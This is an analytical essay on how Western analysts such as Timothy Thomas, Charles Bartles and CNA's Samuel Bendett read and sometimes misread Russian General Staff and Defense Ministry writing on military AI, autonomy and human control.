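# How Western Analysts Read Russian General Staff Academy Writing on Military AI

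## The Russian texts and the people who read them

Russian officers and military scientists write a good deal about artificial intelligence, and since the late 2010s their professional journals have carried articles on how it will affect weapons, staff work and commanders' decisions. A small group of Western analysts has translated and interpreted these articles, often for readers in the American armed forces. Timothy Thomas and Charles Bartles read the military journals closely. Samuel Bendett and others at CNA, an American research organization, survey published material of every kind, from laws and speeches to product brochures. Dmitry Adamsky, who teaches in Israel, uses Russian writing to reconstruct the strategic ideas behind it.

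Western analysts all face the same difficulty, which is that an article in a military journal is the work of a particular officer, and how much it reveals about Russian intentions depends partly on that officer's job. Some of the literature can be attributed to the General Staff or its Academy, but less than one might expect.

### Academies and institutes

The General Staff is the central organ of Russian military command. Its college, the Military Academy of the General Staff (the General Staff Academy) in Moscow, trains the country's most senior officers. The Soviet government founded it in 1936, building on courses for higher commanders at an older academy. Students traditionally enter as lieutenant colonels, colonels or new major generals, usually in their late thirties and after graduating from their own service's academy. They stay for two years, and most who are not yet generals become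 generals soon afterwards. Valery Gerasimov, Chief of the General Staff since 2012, graduated in 1997.

The Academy also supplies the General Staff with ideas. According to Thomas's *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov* (2019), Gerasimov pressed its professors to train officers who could develop new concepts of fighting, and encouraged the officers to be inventive. CNA's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) ranks the Academy as the most influential academic institution in the Defense Ministry.

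The Academy of Military Sciences, despite its similar name, is a scholarly society and does not train officers for command. Formally non-governmental, it registered in 1994 and received President Yeltsin's approval by decree the next year. Its members come from the armed forces, the security services, the defence industry and civilian research, and in the mid-2000s only about 30 percent of them were in active service. McDermott (2021) explains in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* that Makhmut Gareev, the general who founded the society, wanted civilians from outside government to join the discussion of future war. The society matters to Western readers mainly because the Chief of the General Staff addresses it every year. Thomas counts seven such speeches by Gerasimov between 2013 and 2019, including the one behind a much-quoted article of 2013. The society has since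 moved closer to the General Staff, with Gerasimov becoming its president in 2021 after Gareev's death in 2019.

The Defense Ministry also has research institutes, whose staff do applied work to order. Its 46th Central Scientific Research Institute, for instance, studies how Russia should develop and buy weapons. Other centres, such as the Center for Military-Strategic Studies, are under the General Staff. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington thinks it likely that units of this kind drafted the 2020 and 2024 versions of Russia's nuclear doctrine. If so, the public sees some of the system's most consequential thinking only in finished official documents, with no signed article in which an analyst could follow the argument.

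People move between these bodies and hold positions in several at once. McDermott mentions a retired naval captain, Edvard Shevelev, who was a professor of the Academy of Military Sciences, worked at a civilian state academy and collaborated with the General Staff Academy. A byline may therefore name only one of the institutions a writer works with.

### The journals

Most of the AI articles that Western analysts cite appeared in *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl*), a monthly of about a hundred pages with a print run of 1,580 copies in 2018. It began in 1918 under another title and took its present one in 1937. According to the Max Planck Digital Library, the Soviet authorities restricted it to generals, admirals and officers during the Cold War and lifted the classification in 1989. Before then, Western readers needed a leaked or captured copy, but they can now download most issues.

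CNA names the General Staff as the journal's publisher, and McDermott calls it the General Staff's official journal. Formally, it belongs to the Defense Ministry, which founded it and issues it through the Red Star publishing house. Luzin, in *How successful is Russia's military propaganda media*, accordingly lists it with the newspaper *Red Star* among the periodicals of the armed forces. The Max Planck Digital Library describes the arrangement most exactly, saying that the journal appears under the auspices of the ministry and is directly subordinate to the General Staff. The analysts are therefore right that the General Staff oversees the journal, but it is not the formal publisher.

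Even under supervision, the journal serves at least some of the time as a forum for the profession, so not every article is a statement of policy. In 2005 two naval officers, Vice Admiral Gladyshev and Captain Ivanov, used it to call for fundamentally new approaches in Russian military science. McDermott reports that they believed the field had largely lost its power to predict. However, CEPA finds that the military thinkers who regularly advise the ministry avoid contradicting the official line and veil their criticism. It also finds that they concede Russian combat aviation has done badly in Ukraine and place their hopes in air combat systems with AI. Enthusiasm for a technology can therefore be an indirect admission of weakness as well as a forecast.

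Analysts also often cite two other periodicals. The Academy of Military Sciences publishes the *Vestnik*, which appears in English-language footnotes as the academy's Journal, Herald or Bulletin. *Armeyskiy Sbornik*, which Thomas translates as Army Journal, is a magazine for serving officers. It can also include pieces by senior figures, such as Gerasimov's address to a Moscow security conference, which it printed in May 2015.

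### The main articles on AI

A handful of texts recur in Western discussion.

| Authors | Affiliation | Article |
|---|---|---|
| V.M. Burenok, R.A. Durnev, K.Yu. Kryukov | Burenok: Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences | "Smart Weapons", *Armament and Economics*, no. 1, 2018 |
| O.V. Maslennikov and co-authors | Maslennikov: Defense Ministry | "Intellectualization Is an Important Component of Digitization of the Armed Forces", *Military Thought*, no. 7, 2020 |
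| V.B. Zarudnitsky | Head of the General Staff Academy | "The Nature and Content of Military Conflicts", *Military Thought*, no. 1, 2021 |
| D.V. Galkin, P.A. Polyandra (CNA's spelling), A.V. Stepanov | Defense Ministry, Bauman Moscow State Technical University, or both | "The State and Prospects of Employment of AI in Military Affairs", *Military Thought*, no. 1, 2021 |
| V.M. Burenok | Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences | "Artificial Intelligence in the Military Confrontation of the Future", *Military Thought*, no. 4, 2021 |

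Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky has headed the General Staff Academy since November 2017. His article covers armed conflict as a whole, and AI is one of its topics. He considers greater autonomy for military robots inevitable and expects soldiers to assign tasks to the machines instead of controlling them. He also says Russia should build self-learning systems that can process large volumes of data, for uses from intelligence and weapons management to strategic forecasting.

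Zarudnitsky adds that AI is helping to bring about new "forms" of employing the armed forces. "Forms and methods" is a standard pair in Russian military language, though an English reader can easily take it for padding. A form is, roughly, the way military action is organized. His examples, quoted in Fink's *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021), are a strategic operation of general-purpose forces, an operation of strategic deterrent forces, and a global military campaign. A method is the way troops and weapons act within such a framework. The use of robots in groups, which he also recommends, would count as one. Russian officers regard the study of forms and methods as part of a science with its own laws, so a general who announces a new form is making a claim within an established discipline.

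Much of the vocabulary comes from Maslennikov and his co-authors, who had also published on the subject in 2019. They use "digitization" for the widespread introduction of information technology into the military, and "intellectualization" more narrowly for the spread of AI that can perform creative functions people normally reserve for themselves. The title of Maslennikov's 2020 article calls intellectualization a component of digitization. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* that neither term has an official definition, and their own running text gives one definition for both. They also found a 2008 description in which "intelligent" meant something much more modest, systems using expert knowledge that people had stored in databases beforehand. The main claim of Maslennikov's 2020 article is optimistic, that AI adds to a soldier's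 experience a power of prediction no human has.

Colonels Galkin, Polyandra and Stepanov published a more technical article in the same issue as Zarudnitsky. Edmonds and colleagues cite their argument that today's narrow AI systems lack a common environment in which to work together, and that a country that built one could let its systems find and strike targets on their own. People might then disappear from the tactical level of war altogether. The colonels were more cautious about nuclear weapons, where they wanted AI to analyse the political and military situation but people to make the final decision. Their evidence included two American sources, a report from the research organization RAND and an article proposing an automated nuclear command system for the United States, so a Western analyst who translates such a passage is partly reading Western debates.

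Major General Vladimir Burenok, of the reserve, is the sceptic of the group, or at least the strictest about terminology. In 2018 he and his co-authors held that AI could not produce ingenious or daring solutions for a commander, because the data to train it did not exist. His 2021 article complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call any programmed device AI. As Fink explains his distinction, an automated system follows algorithms written for foreseen cases, while an intellectualized one decides under serious uncertainty, from incomplete and conflicting information, and can rewrite its own software to handle situations it was not programmed for. Burenok argues that, by this standard, weapons are easier to automate than the command of troops, because situations in battle do not repeat themselves. So far, he says, automation only prepares information for the commander's decision. He ends by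 warning about machines that plan their own behaviour. Another of his 2021 articles, *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs*, describes eight problems in reconciling such systems with international humanitarian law.

### Whose views are these?

Of these authors, only Zarudnitsky clearly writes from the General Staff Academy. CNA took him to be speaking for the whole institution, which is a reasonable but unproven reading of an article by its head. When Burenok wrote in 2021, he was president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, a learned body concerned with weapons. He had earlier run the 46th institute, which Fink calls his intellectual home. Maslennikov worked in the Defense Ministry. Edmonds and colleagues list Galkin and his colleagues under the ministry "and/or" Bauman, a leading engineering university, and neither affiliation ties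 them to the General Staff Academy.

"General Staff Academy writing" is therefore often a loose label, and "Defense Ministry writing" would usually be safer. Even careful analysts get institutions wrong. In the same report, Edmonds and colleagues credit Burenok's 2018 article to a "Russian Rocket Forces Academy", which sounds like a school for missile officers, and describe Zarudnitsky as head of the "Military Academy of the Armed Forces".

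Zarudnitsky's college trains people to run large operations, while Burenok has spent his career deciding which weapons are worth developing. When one calls autonomy inevitable and the other doubts that machines can help much with command, the difference may come from their jobs. It is weak evidence of a dispute inside the General Staff and no evidence of one inside its Academy.

Later articles are no easier to attribute to an institution. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Military Thought* published a forecast of future conflicts by Lieutenant General A.V. Serzhantov and two co-authors. The translation in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) spells his name "Sergeantov" and gives the three writers' ranks and academic degrees, which do not show where they worked. Serzhantov and his co-authors expected wide use of unmanned and robotic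 systems, and reported a consensus among military experts that large-scale wars were unlikely before 2030. Zarudnitsky also continued to publish. The reference list of *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems* includes his 2024 article in *Military Thought* on the state's military security and the "new geopolitical map of the world".

### The analysts

Timothy Thomas spent many years at the Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO), a US Army research office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that studies foreign armed forces through their own publications. His main writing on AI came later, at MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government. US European Command, which is responsible for American forces in Europe, sponsored his 2019 study of Gerasimov. Charles Bartles, a Russian-language linguist, was an analyst at FMSO, where he and Lester Grau published on Russian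 weapons and organization as well as ideas.

Samuel Bendett works in the Russia programme at CNA, a non-profit that works largely for the US Navy and other parts of the Pentagon. He co-wrote the 2021 survey with Jeffrey Edmonds and six others for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's office for military AI. It followed more than twenty fortnightly newsletters on the same subject. Anya Fink, another co-author, reviewed Burenok's article in her own name for the NATO Defense College.

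Dmitry Adamsky, a professor at Reichman University in Herzliya, is an academic outsider among these analysts. He studies strategic culture, the inherited habits and beliefs that shape how a country's security elite thinks about force. He is best known for the term "cross-domain coercion", which he uses for a Russian approach that combines nuclear, conventional and informational pressure in a single campaign.

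## Timothy Thomas and Charles Bartles: close reading of military journals

Thomas and Bartles both believe that Russian officers use some bland-looking words with precise meanings, and that American readers who do not know those meanings tend to supply their own. Both therefore spend a lot of time on vocabulary. Thomas goes on to suggest what Russia might do next, while Bartles mostly corrects other people's readings.

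### How Thomas reads the journals

Thomas (2016) gives the fullest account of the method in *Thinking Like A Russian Officer*, a monograph on 45 articles, most of them from *Military Thought*. He starts with Russian definitions taken from military encyclopedias, older books and the journals themselves. A 1975 Soviet book, for instance, distinguishes a forecast (what may occur) from a plan (what is supposed to occur). Forecasting in this sense is a regular military discipline that covers the political situation, the enemy's plans, each side's weapons and the economy that has to pay for them. Its long-range form looks more than ten years ahead. A Russian general who predicts wars between robots may therefore be doing a routine part of his job, and his prediction does not imply that anyone has ordered such robots.

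Next he traces the term "correlation of forces", a comparison of the two sides' combat power in both quality and quantity, through the decades. Soviet writers of the late 1960s extended it to politics, the economy and even the commander's skill, and in 2014 Gerasimov was still asking research institutes to determine the best correlation for Russia's forces. Gerasimov also used "forms and methods" eleven times in his 2013 speech, and Thomas complains that hardly anyone commented on it. But these terms are less settled than their dictionary definitions suggest. In 2010, two contributors to *Military Thought* rejected the standard definition of a "method" and wrote their own.

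Thomas's *Russian Military Thought* (2019) includes a chapter on reflexive control, which means feeding an opponent information that leads them to choose, apparently freely, what one wants. Thomas counts it among the Russian ideas that Western analysts seldom discuss. They prefer their own concepts, such as hybrid war, the "grey zone" between peace and war, and "anti-access/area denial", or keeping an enemy's forces out of a region. He considers these concepts valuable but objects to mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that another country thinks in the same terms.

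Thomas also ranked the writers. His first group in 2016 consisted of Gareev, Gerasimov and Colonel General Andrei Kartapolov, who had recently headed the General Staff's Main Operations Directorate. Two pairs of prolific co-authors came next, and everyone else went into a fourth group. He also took an article's appearing first in an issue as a sign of its importance. One of the pairs, Chekinov and Bogdanov, had written for years about "new-generation" war but switched to "new-type" war after Kartapolov used that phrase. Thomas thought they were probably following an official source. If he is right, three articles that use the same phrase may express only one independent opinion.

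The last step is to infer what Russia might do, and definitions help less here. Russian officers often write about how the West fights. Thomas asked whether they meant the West or were describing their own methods under a foreign label, as Soviet authors used to do. He concluded that nearly everything they describe is also part of the Russian repertoire, since Russian operations often look much the same. That may be true, but it makes his reading very hard to refute, because a passage about American methods then counts as evidence about Russian ones whatever its author meant.

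An analyst can also read a favourite term into a text. Western analysts use the abbreviation SODCIT for a Russian concept, strategic operations to destroy an enemy's critically important targets. In *Russia's Conduct of War*, Thomas (2021) summarizes a speech in which Gerasimov spoke of strikes on such targets, and inserts "SODCIT?" in brackets. By the end of the chapter, Thomas has dropped the question mark and also applies the term to Gerasimov's worries about Russia's own infrastructure.

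Thomas goes further in his chapter on space, where he suggests that Russia may already have developed an "operational maneuver group" in space. In the Soviet army, these groups were formations meant to break through and fight deep in the enemy's rear, and Gareev wrote in 2012 that they would "obviously be used in some form or another" in future. Thomas combines this remark with press reports of inspection satellites, lasers and jammers, but he cites no Russian author who proposes such a group in space. His suggestion is an interesting guess about hardware by someone who knows Soviet theory well, but its starting point is a term from that theory.

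### The "Gerasimov Doctrine"

The best-known misreading of a Russian military text shows why analysts like these are needed. In February 2013 Gerasimov published "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight" in *Voyenno-Promyshlennyy Kuryer* (Military-Industrial Courier, or VPK), a newspaper about the armed forces and the arms industry. Robert Coalson, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, translated it. In July 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, the British analyst Mark Galeotti posted the translation on his blog with comments, under a title that included "Gerasimov Doctrine". He wanted a catchy title and said in the post that it was not a doctrine. Many readers still took the phrase as the name of a Russian plan for hybrid war, a mixture of military force, subversion and propaganda. Galeotti apologized for the phrase in *Foreign Policy* in 2018.

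*Getting Gerasimov Right* (Bartles, 2015) had already explained that readers misunderstood what kind of text they were reading, and that the trouble did not come from a mistranslated word. Gerasimov wrote before the protests in Kyiv that led to the annexation of Crimea, and could not have foreseen them. His job requires him to think about future war, and "foresight" in his article's title is a technical term, which a Russian definition describes as "the process of cognition regarding possible changes in military affairs". Bartles concludes that Gerasimov was describing the world as he saw it, not proposing a new way of fighting.

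Bartles also notes that Americans tend to equate the General Staff with their own Joint Chiefs of Staff, a small case of mirror-imaging. Gerasimov has far more authority than any American officer, with duties that the United States divides among the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the regional commands and others. He chose to publish in VPK, which has a much larger readership than the "rather dry" *Military Thought*, and Bartles suspects that he was addressing politicians. The Defense Ministry competes with the intelligence and security services for money, and the article may have been a way of telling the leadership that the ministry could handle the new threats.

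Those threats were mainly Western. According to Bartles, Russian officers believe that the United States used to overthrow governments by invasion and now does it by encouraging an opposition, through the media and non-governmental organizations, until the state collapses. Gerasimov's article included a chart in which non-military measures, such as sanctions and diplomatic pressure, outnumber military ones by about four to one. Bartles, who translated the chart, explains that the West sees such measures as ways to avoid war, whereas Russia sees them as part of war. The ratio describes modern conflict in general, so reading it as a Russian plan changes its meaning. Even Thomas, a careful analyst, writes in one place that countries now use non-military measures in this proportion and in another that they will, and the future tense makes an observation sound like an intention.

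Bartles goes too far when he reports that Russian officers consider hybrid war a wholly Western concept and mention it only when they discuss the West. In an October 2015 article that Thomas quotes, Chekinov and Bogdanov use "new-type" and "hybrid" war as synonyms. The two officers write that information operations "in future wars" will have to follow the principles of this kind of war, which is hard to read as a remark about the West alone.

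Bartles's warning about prediction is more important. Gerasimov wrote that every war has its own logic, and Bartles infers that the models Western analysts built from Crimea and eastern Ukraine may help to explain those operations but will not predict the next one. Thomas often quotes the same line, yet his own analysis ends with a prediction. The "Gerasimov Doctrine" label persisted. Fridman (2019), in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*, returned to it six years after Gerasimov's article and linked it to a Western failure to act ahead of Russia.

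Bartles later applied the same principle to equipment and organization. In a comment printed with McDermott (2022), in *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*, he argued that Russia and the United States are modernizing in different ways, so Russia's success "should not be assessed solely through a Western lens". This is good advice, because Russia may have an AI programme of its own even if an American analyst finds no copy of an American one. But an army can also fail by its own standards. The book came out in July 2022, five months into the invasion of Ukraine, and the war is evidence about Russian modernization by either standard, provided that the analyst first establishes what the Russians were trying to build.

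### Working through translators

Thomas's close reading often depends on translations by Harold Orenstein of Leavenworth, Kansas. Thomas says that without Orenstein's help the 2019 report would lack many key details. Orenstein also translated both of the Gerasimov speeches that open the 2021 paper and many of the articles it uses from the Academy of Military Sciences. Other passages come from a commercial English edition of *Military Thought*, and Canadian government translators translated the 1975 book on forecasting.

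Relying on one translator helps someone who tracks terms, because one person is likely to translate a word the same way each time. But a poor translation is also likely to recur, and the consistency can reassure English readers, who don't see the error.

Two phrases in Thomas's pages on AI appear to be mistranslations, and both obscure how much the machine does by itself, the question that matters most to readers of these articles. In a 2019 article, Maslennikov and three co-authors define "informatization" as the introduction of modern information technology into what the English version calls "ergative systems". "Ergative" is a term from grammar. The Russian was presumably *ergaticheskiy*, an engineering word for systems that people and machines operate together, so the mistranslation obscures the human role in a definition of military automation. Thomas also reports that Russia's national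 AI strategy singles out "self-contained" robotic systems, where the Russian probably meant "autonomous". He does not name a translator for either text.

### The chapter on AI

Part eleven of *Russia's Conduct of War*, which Thomas wrote for the US Army's Futures and Concepts Center in January 2021, covers AI and quantum computing in five pages. As usual, he begins with a Russian definition, this time from the national strategy of October 2019. It describes AI as technology that simulates human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and that performs specific tasks at least about as well as people do. The definition was a good place to start because Burenok later used a similar test to distinguish automated from intellectualized systems.

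The chapter then moves to ERA, a Defense Ministry research park with more than 40 laboratories at Anapa on the Black Sea. The park began with eight research fields, and AI was one of six that the ministry planned to add. An army magazine reported in August 2020 that the ministry had specified these six that year. Thomas nevertheless says AI is central to many of the park's capabilities, and concludes from the full list of fields that Russia is seriously committed to a world-class military. Such a list is better evidence of what a ministry would like to have than of its commitment to getting it. The chapter's most concrete item is a short passage on "Kashtan" (Chestnut), a project to build an experimental system for developing and training neural networks for military use. Thomas notes that his source, a Russian news story with a sum of 390 million roubles in its headline, appeared on April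 Fool's Day.

For the officers' own views, Thomas turns to the same 2019 article by Maslennikov, a major general who headed the ministry's Information Systems Department, and three co-authors. Most of what he reports from it is general, such as the claim that countries that master control systems, precision weapons and robotics gain an advantage. One much stronger sentence, in Thomas's paraphrase, says that making decisions and preparing them "are the prerogatives of machines or AI systems". Thomas gives neither the original wording nor the context, so a reader cannot tell whether the four officers were describing the present, forecasting, or reporting foreign ideas. One line of paraphrase is not enough to establish that Maslennikov meant to hand decisions to machines, which would make him far more confident than Burenok about automating command.

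Thomas reports finding only one article in contemporary military journals with "artificial intelligence" in its title. But the notes to his own chapter on robots cite a second, "Air Controller with Artificial Intelligence," from the July 2018 issue of *Armeyskiy Sbornik*. The 2021 articles by Galkin's group and Burenok came too late for his count. Searching titles for that phrase also misses Maslennikov's 2020 article, which uses "intellectualization" instead. This is an odd lapse for a scholar who tells others to follow the Russian terms, and the count is poor evidence of how much officers were writing about AI.

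The one article Thomas found, by Bukharov and Polyakov in *Military Thought* in 2019, is about forecasting. It lists the strengths and faults of existing methods and proposes artificial neural networks instead, because these process data quickly, can build complicated models and can handle cases that were not in the training data. The proposal's importance, which an American reader might miss, is clear from Thomas's earlier chapter on forecasting. In 2016 Major General Kruglov had asked in the same journal for new forecasts every three to six months, and had reported that Putin wanted a "smart" system of military analysis and planning. Bukharov and Polyakov were offering a tool for a job that the General Staff already considered essential, although Thomas does not draw this connection in the AI chapter.

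Thomas also cites a civilian article by Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev from the foreign-policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs*. They discuss malicious uses of AI that could destabilize a society, such as fake videos that start a financial panic or a war, driverless vehicles that deliver explosives, and "prognostic weapons", which use predictions about unrest or elections to change the outcome in the user's favour. Thomas sees implications for the psychological side of Russian information warfare, and the examples would interest a planner who practised reflexive control. However, Bazarkina and Pashentsev present them as threats and want systems that could warn society about them, so this is another text whose description of danger may or may not reflect Russian plans.

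### A quotation at third hand

Thomas writes in his introduction that he uses only Russian sources, but he also cites Western ones. Putin's remark that one has to hit first if a fight is unavoidable comes from *Moscow Rules*, a book by the British author Keir Giles, and the material on Russian hacking of the American power grid comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. Other notes cite the Associated Press, *Business Insider*, *Wired* and *The Economist*. CNA's analysts also use a wide range of sources, but they emphasize this. Most of Thomas's Western citations are harmless background. The exception is in the AI chapter, where the footnote to the longest quotation about the military value of AI reads only "Sukhankin".

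Sergey Sukhankin writes regularly for *Eurasia Daily Monitor*, a newsletter of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. The quotation matches a passage in the newsletter's *The Three 'Faces' of Russia's AI Strategy* almost word for word, including the odd phrase that special attention "must be diverted to AI". The newsletter had translated the passage from a VPK article of 24 September 2019. Thomas therefore got the words through an American publication that had already selected and translated them.

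Thomas then cut a sentence himself. In his quotation, the writer says that Russia needs cheaper and more effective means to meet the challenges ahead, should combine direct and asymmetric measures, and will find "unlimited prospects" in AI. Thomas has an ellipsis between the first and second points, where Eurasia Daily Monitor has a sentence saying that a "forerunner's strategy" would only widen the gap with the United States. The newsletter gives the Russian in brackets, *strategiya dogoniayushego*, which means the opposite, the strategy of someone trying to catch up. The writer was arguing that Russia could not afford to chase a country that spends far more on its forces, and had to find something cheaper. Because Thomas omits the sentence and the only English version mistranslates it, the passage looks like a declaration of ambition rather than an argument from weakness.

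Bartles describes VPK as a private newspaper owned by Almaz-Antey, a company under partial state control. Almaz-Antey makes air-defence missiles, so an appeal in VPK for more spending on domestic military technology suits its business, though the appeal may well be sincere. In his conclusions, Thomas attributes the line about special attention to "one Russian theorist", but neither he nor the newsletter names the writer.

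## CNA and Samuel Bendett: surveying Russian military AI from open sources

CNA's analysts study who in Russia works on AI, who pays for the work, and what the armed forces hope to get from it, whereas Thomas and Bartles interpret the wording of particular texts. The CNA analysts rely on open sources, meaning published material rather than secret intelligence, and they use much more of it than someone who mainly reads journals. This makes one odd article less likely to mislead them, but they give each article less attention, and later reports can repeat an argument without its author or date.

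### The 2021 survey

Edmonds and colleagues spent about a year on their survey for the Pentagon's AI office. The fortnightly newsletters came first and helped the team learn which organizations mattered, how they were connected, and where it needed to do more research. For the survey, the team collected Russian laws, official statements, manufacturers' product information, military journals, conference proceedings and individual publications. The government chapter could draw on many official documents, while the military chapter relied more on Russian news reports.

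The team also warns that many people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it. It consulted CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence to judge technical claims but did not attempt a technical review. Both limits matter most for the military chapter, which had to use a good deal of what Fink, one of the co-authors, later called "breathless media coverage" of individual Russian systems. Fink also complained that serious analysis was scarce.

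The survey includes an appendix of about 25 pages on Russian military systems "related" to AI or autonomy, a broader category than weapons with working AI. Burenok complains that people call any programmed device AI, which is a good reason not to measure Russian progress by the length of such a list.

Gaps in the published record are also hard to interpret, because analysts working from open sources cannot easily tell secrecy from lack of interest. Russian leaders and officers write a great deal about psychological warfare, but Edmonds and colleagues found much less on how AI would be used in it. They suggest that the subject may be too technical for general articles, or that the cyber methods involved may be secret.

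The wider search corrected one mistake. Thomas had found only one article in the military journals with "artificial intelligence" in its title, but the survey cites Burenok's 2018 article, whose full title includes the phrase "the future of artificial intelligence in military affairs". It appeared in *Armament and Economics*, which someone who mostly reads *Military Thought* could easily miss.

### Human control and "inevitable" autonomy

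The survey's main finding is that Russian officials and officers insist on human control but also expect machines to operate without it. Putin told a conference in December 2020 that AI systems would never replace people and should be "faithful assistants". Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, argued in 2018 that new technologies will not work without people because people create them. Yet Zarudnitsky called greater autonomy inevitable, and Galkin's group imagined a tactical battlefield with no people on it. Edmonds and colleagues could not find a Russian account of where human control would end and machines would begin to act independently.

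They think the sense of inevitability comes partly from how Russians read American and Chinese intentions. That would explain how an officer can prefer human control and still predict full autonomy, if he believes that Russia's rivals will adopt it and that an army that waits for human decisions will be too slow. But Russian readings of the United States can be as selective as American readings of Russia. Galkin and his co-authors discussed the American proposal for an automated nuclear command system without mentioning that Lieutenant General Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's AI office, had publicly rejected its logic in September 2019. The CNA survey, which Shanahan's office later commissioned, pointed out the omission.

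The evidence for the "inevitable" side is weaker than the survey's summary suggests. The summary refers to "total autonomy", but in the survey's paraphrase Zarudnitsky predicts only greater autonomy for military robots. The idea of total autonomy comes mainly from speculation by Galkin's group.

Edmonds and colleagues also make the sceptical side look larger than it is. In the main text, they use Burenok's 2018 article for the fear that machines will set their own goals, then for the view of "analysts" that AI cannot find daring solutions, and a page later for a list of what Russia can realistically achieve, which they credit to the wrong institution. Only the footnotes show that all three points come from the same article. There probably was still a real debate, since Burenok and Zarudnitsky do differ.

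The survey also considers Perimeter, a Soviet command system that Russia is thought to have kept, which can order nuclear retaliation if an attack has incapacitated the leadership. Because Perimeter apparently includes a human command unit, Edmonds and colleagues infer a preference for semi-automatic systems. That inference is reasonable for nuclear weapons, but it is little help in predicting how much autonomy the army would accept in a drone.

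### Two versions of Zarudnitsky

What analysts take from an article depends a good deal on the question they are asking. Fink contributed to both the survey and the review of Burenok, and both use Zarudnitsky's January 2021 article. The survey presents Zarudnitsky as answering the sceptics, so the important sentence there is the one about the inevitable move from human control to autonomy. Fink's review leaves that sentence out and quotes him on self-learning systems and new forms of employing troops, because she wants to show that AI matters to the armed forces.

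Even when Fink and the survey use the same sentence, they give it different force. In Fink's version, self-learning AI is "an important direction" for the development of the forces, while in the survey, building it is "crucial". Fink quotes most of the sentence directly, so her wording is probably closer to the Russian, and it sounds more like a general listing priorities than one raising an alarm. But her gloss on the passage about forms is somewhat imprecise. She says AI will affect the armed forces "and how they fight", which is true of almost any new weapon, whereas Thomas would have examined the word "forms".

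The survey gets the name of Zarudnitsky's college wrong, while Fink gets it right. The error probably comes from dropping the middle of the full name, the Military Academy of the General Staff of the Armed Forces. As a result, someone who searched the survey for the General Staff Academy's views could miss those of its head, Zarudnitsky.

### Fink's reading of Burenok

Fink quotes Burenok's April 2021 article at length and examines it much more closely than the survey could examine any single text. Burenok distinguishes automated systems from true AI, and on that basis he expects military AI to resemble today's automated systems, each of which does a narrow range of tasks. He reasons that a machine with a person's range of abilities would cost too much to build and would work less efficiently.

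He thinks command harder to automate than weapons partly for the same reason, since a weapon has a limited job and a commander does not. Burenok lists nine military uses for AI, from predicting accidents and planning the delivery of spare parts to propaganda and cyberattacks, but he also names five problems that developers in Russia and elsewhere have yet to solve:

1. collecting political, military and technical knowledge and putting it into a form in which a machine can identify threats;
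2. modelling how people reason from mixed information in war, and writing programs that do the same;
3. letting a specialist and a machine talk in ordinary language, including informal commands given when lives are at risk;
4. building control algorithms that combine stored knowledge with a constant flow of reconnaissance, weather and map data;
5. training systems while they are in use, so that they accumulate skills.

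Most of these concern command much more than weapons, and Fink expects them to take a long time. She also notes that Burenok names the United States and China as leaders in a technological race and describes American programmes, but says nothing about Chinese ones and avoids comparing either country with Russia. His article is therefore good evidence of what a senior Russian specialist found difficult, but not of how far Russia had got.

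Later research supports him on the difference between weapons and command. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to autumn 2025, cites Russian specialists who rate technologies on a nine-point readiness scale. They rate computer vision, which helps a drone recognize a target, at six to nine, and the processing of Russian military texts at one to three, which means early research. The weakness in text processing is close to Burenok's third problem, and it holds back command in particular because commanders and their staffs spend more than 55 percent of their planning time on documents.

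### After the invasion

*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) compares Russian military AI before and after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Before the invasion, the number of projects grew steadily and officers expressed varied opinions. Afterwards, sanctions cut off technology, many IT workers left the country, and the government began to look for domestic replacements. In September 2022 the Defense Ministry opened a department, announced the year before, to coordinate AI research and purchasing. Bendett found the military's public writing "relatively mute" on generative AI and ChatGPT, and suspected that more detailed arguments had continued in classified settings.

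Some of what Bendett presents as the current debate is old. He reports that "some in the MOD" (the Ministry of Defense) doubt that a neural network can learn the "ingenious, resourceful, creative and high-risk solutions" of a human commander. The survey had used nearly the same words in 2021 to paraphrase Burenok's 2018 article. Bendett was almost certainly passing on a five-year-old argument that predated the war, but he gives no name or date that would let readers know this.

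In *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024), written for CNAS, another Washington think tank, Bendett says that the amount of public data has fallen since the invasion and that it is difficult to estimate whether the ministry has used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. He also mentions a classified programme for military robots, launched in 2014, which "no doubt" discusses autonomy and AI. He is probably right, but he is guessing at the contents of a secret document.

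CSIS partly avoided this problem by adding new sources. Besides journals and official statements, its researcher Kateryna Bondar followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups used by volunteers, engineers and developers close to the army. These channels show tools that no journal had forecast. One is Glaz/Groza, software whose developer is unknown. A drone operator marks a target on the screen, the program calculates its coordinates, and a second tablet calculates how to aim the guns. When the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and the program corrects the aim. This has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. But the aiming calculation uses firing tables loaded in advance, so by Burenok's standard this part is automation, not AI.

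Bondar concludes that Russia has moved away from a single large command system towards small programs for particular tasks, because these help at the front. She too warns that public information is a limited basis for judging how much AI the command systems contain.

### Does "human in the loop" still hold?

A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Bendett reported in 2023 that the Russian military saw this as its guiding approach, although some Russian experts expected it to move entirely to machine decision-making. A year later he described the two views as a sequence in which humans must stay in the loop in the near term and technology will replace them at some "eventual point". This makes Russian thinking seem more coherent than it did in the 2021 survey, but the sequence is compatible with almost any current policy because the replacement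 has no date.

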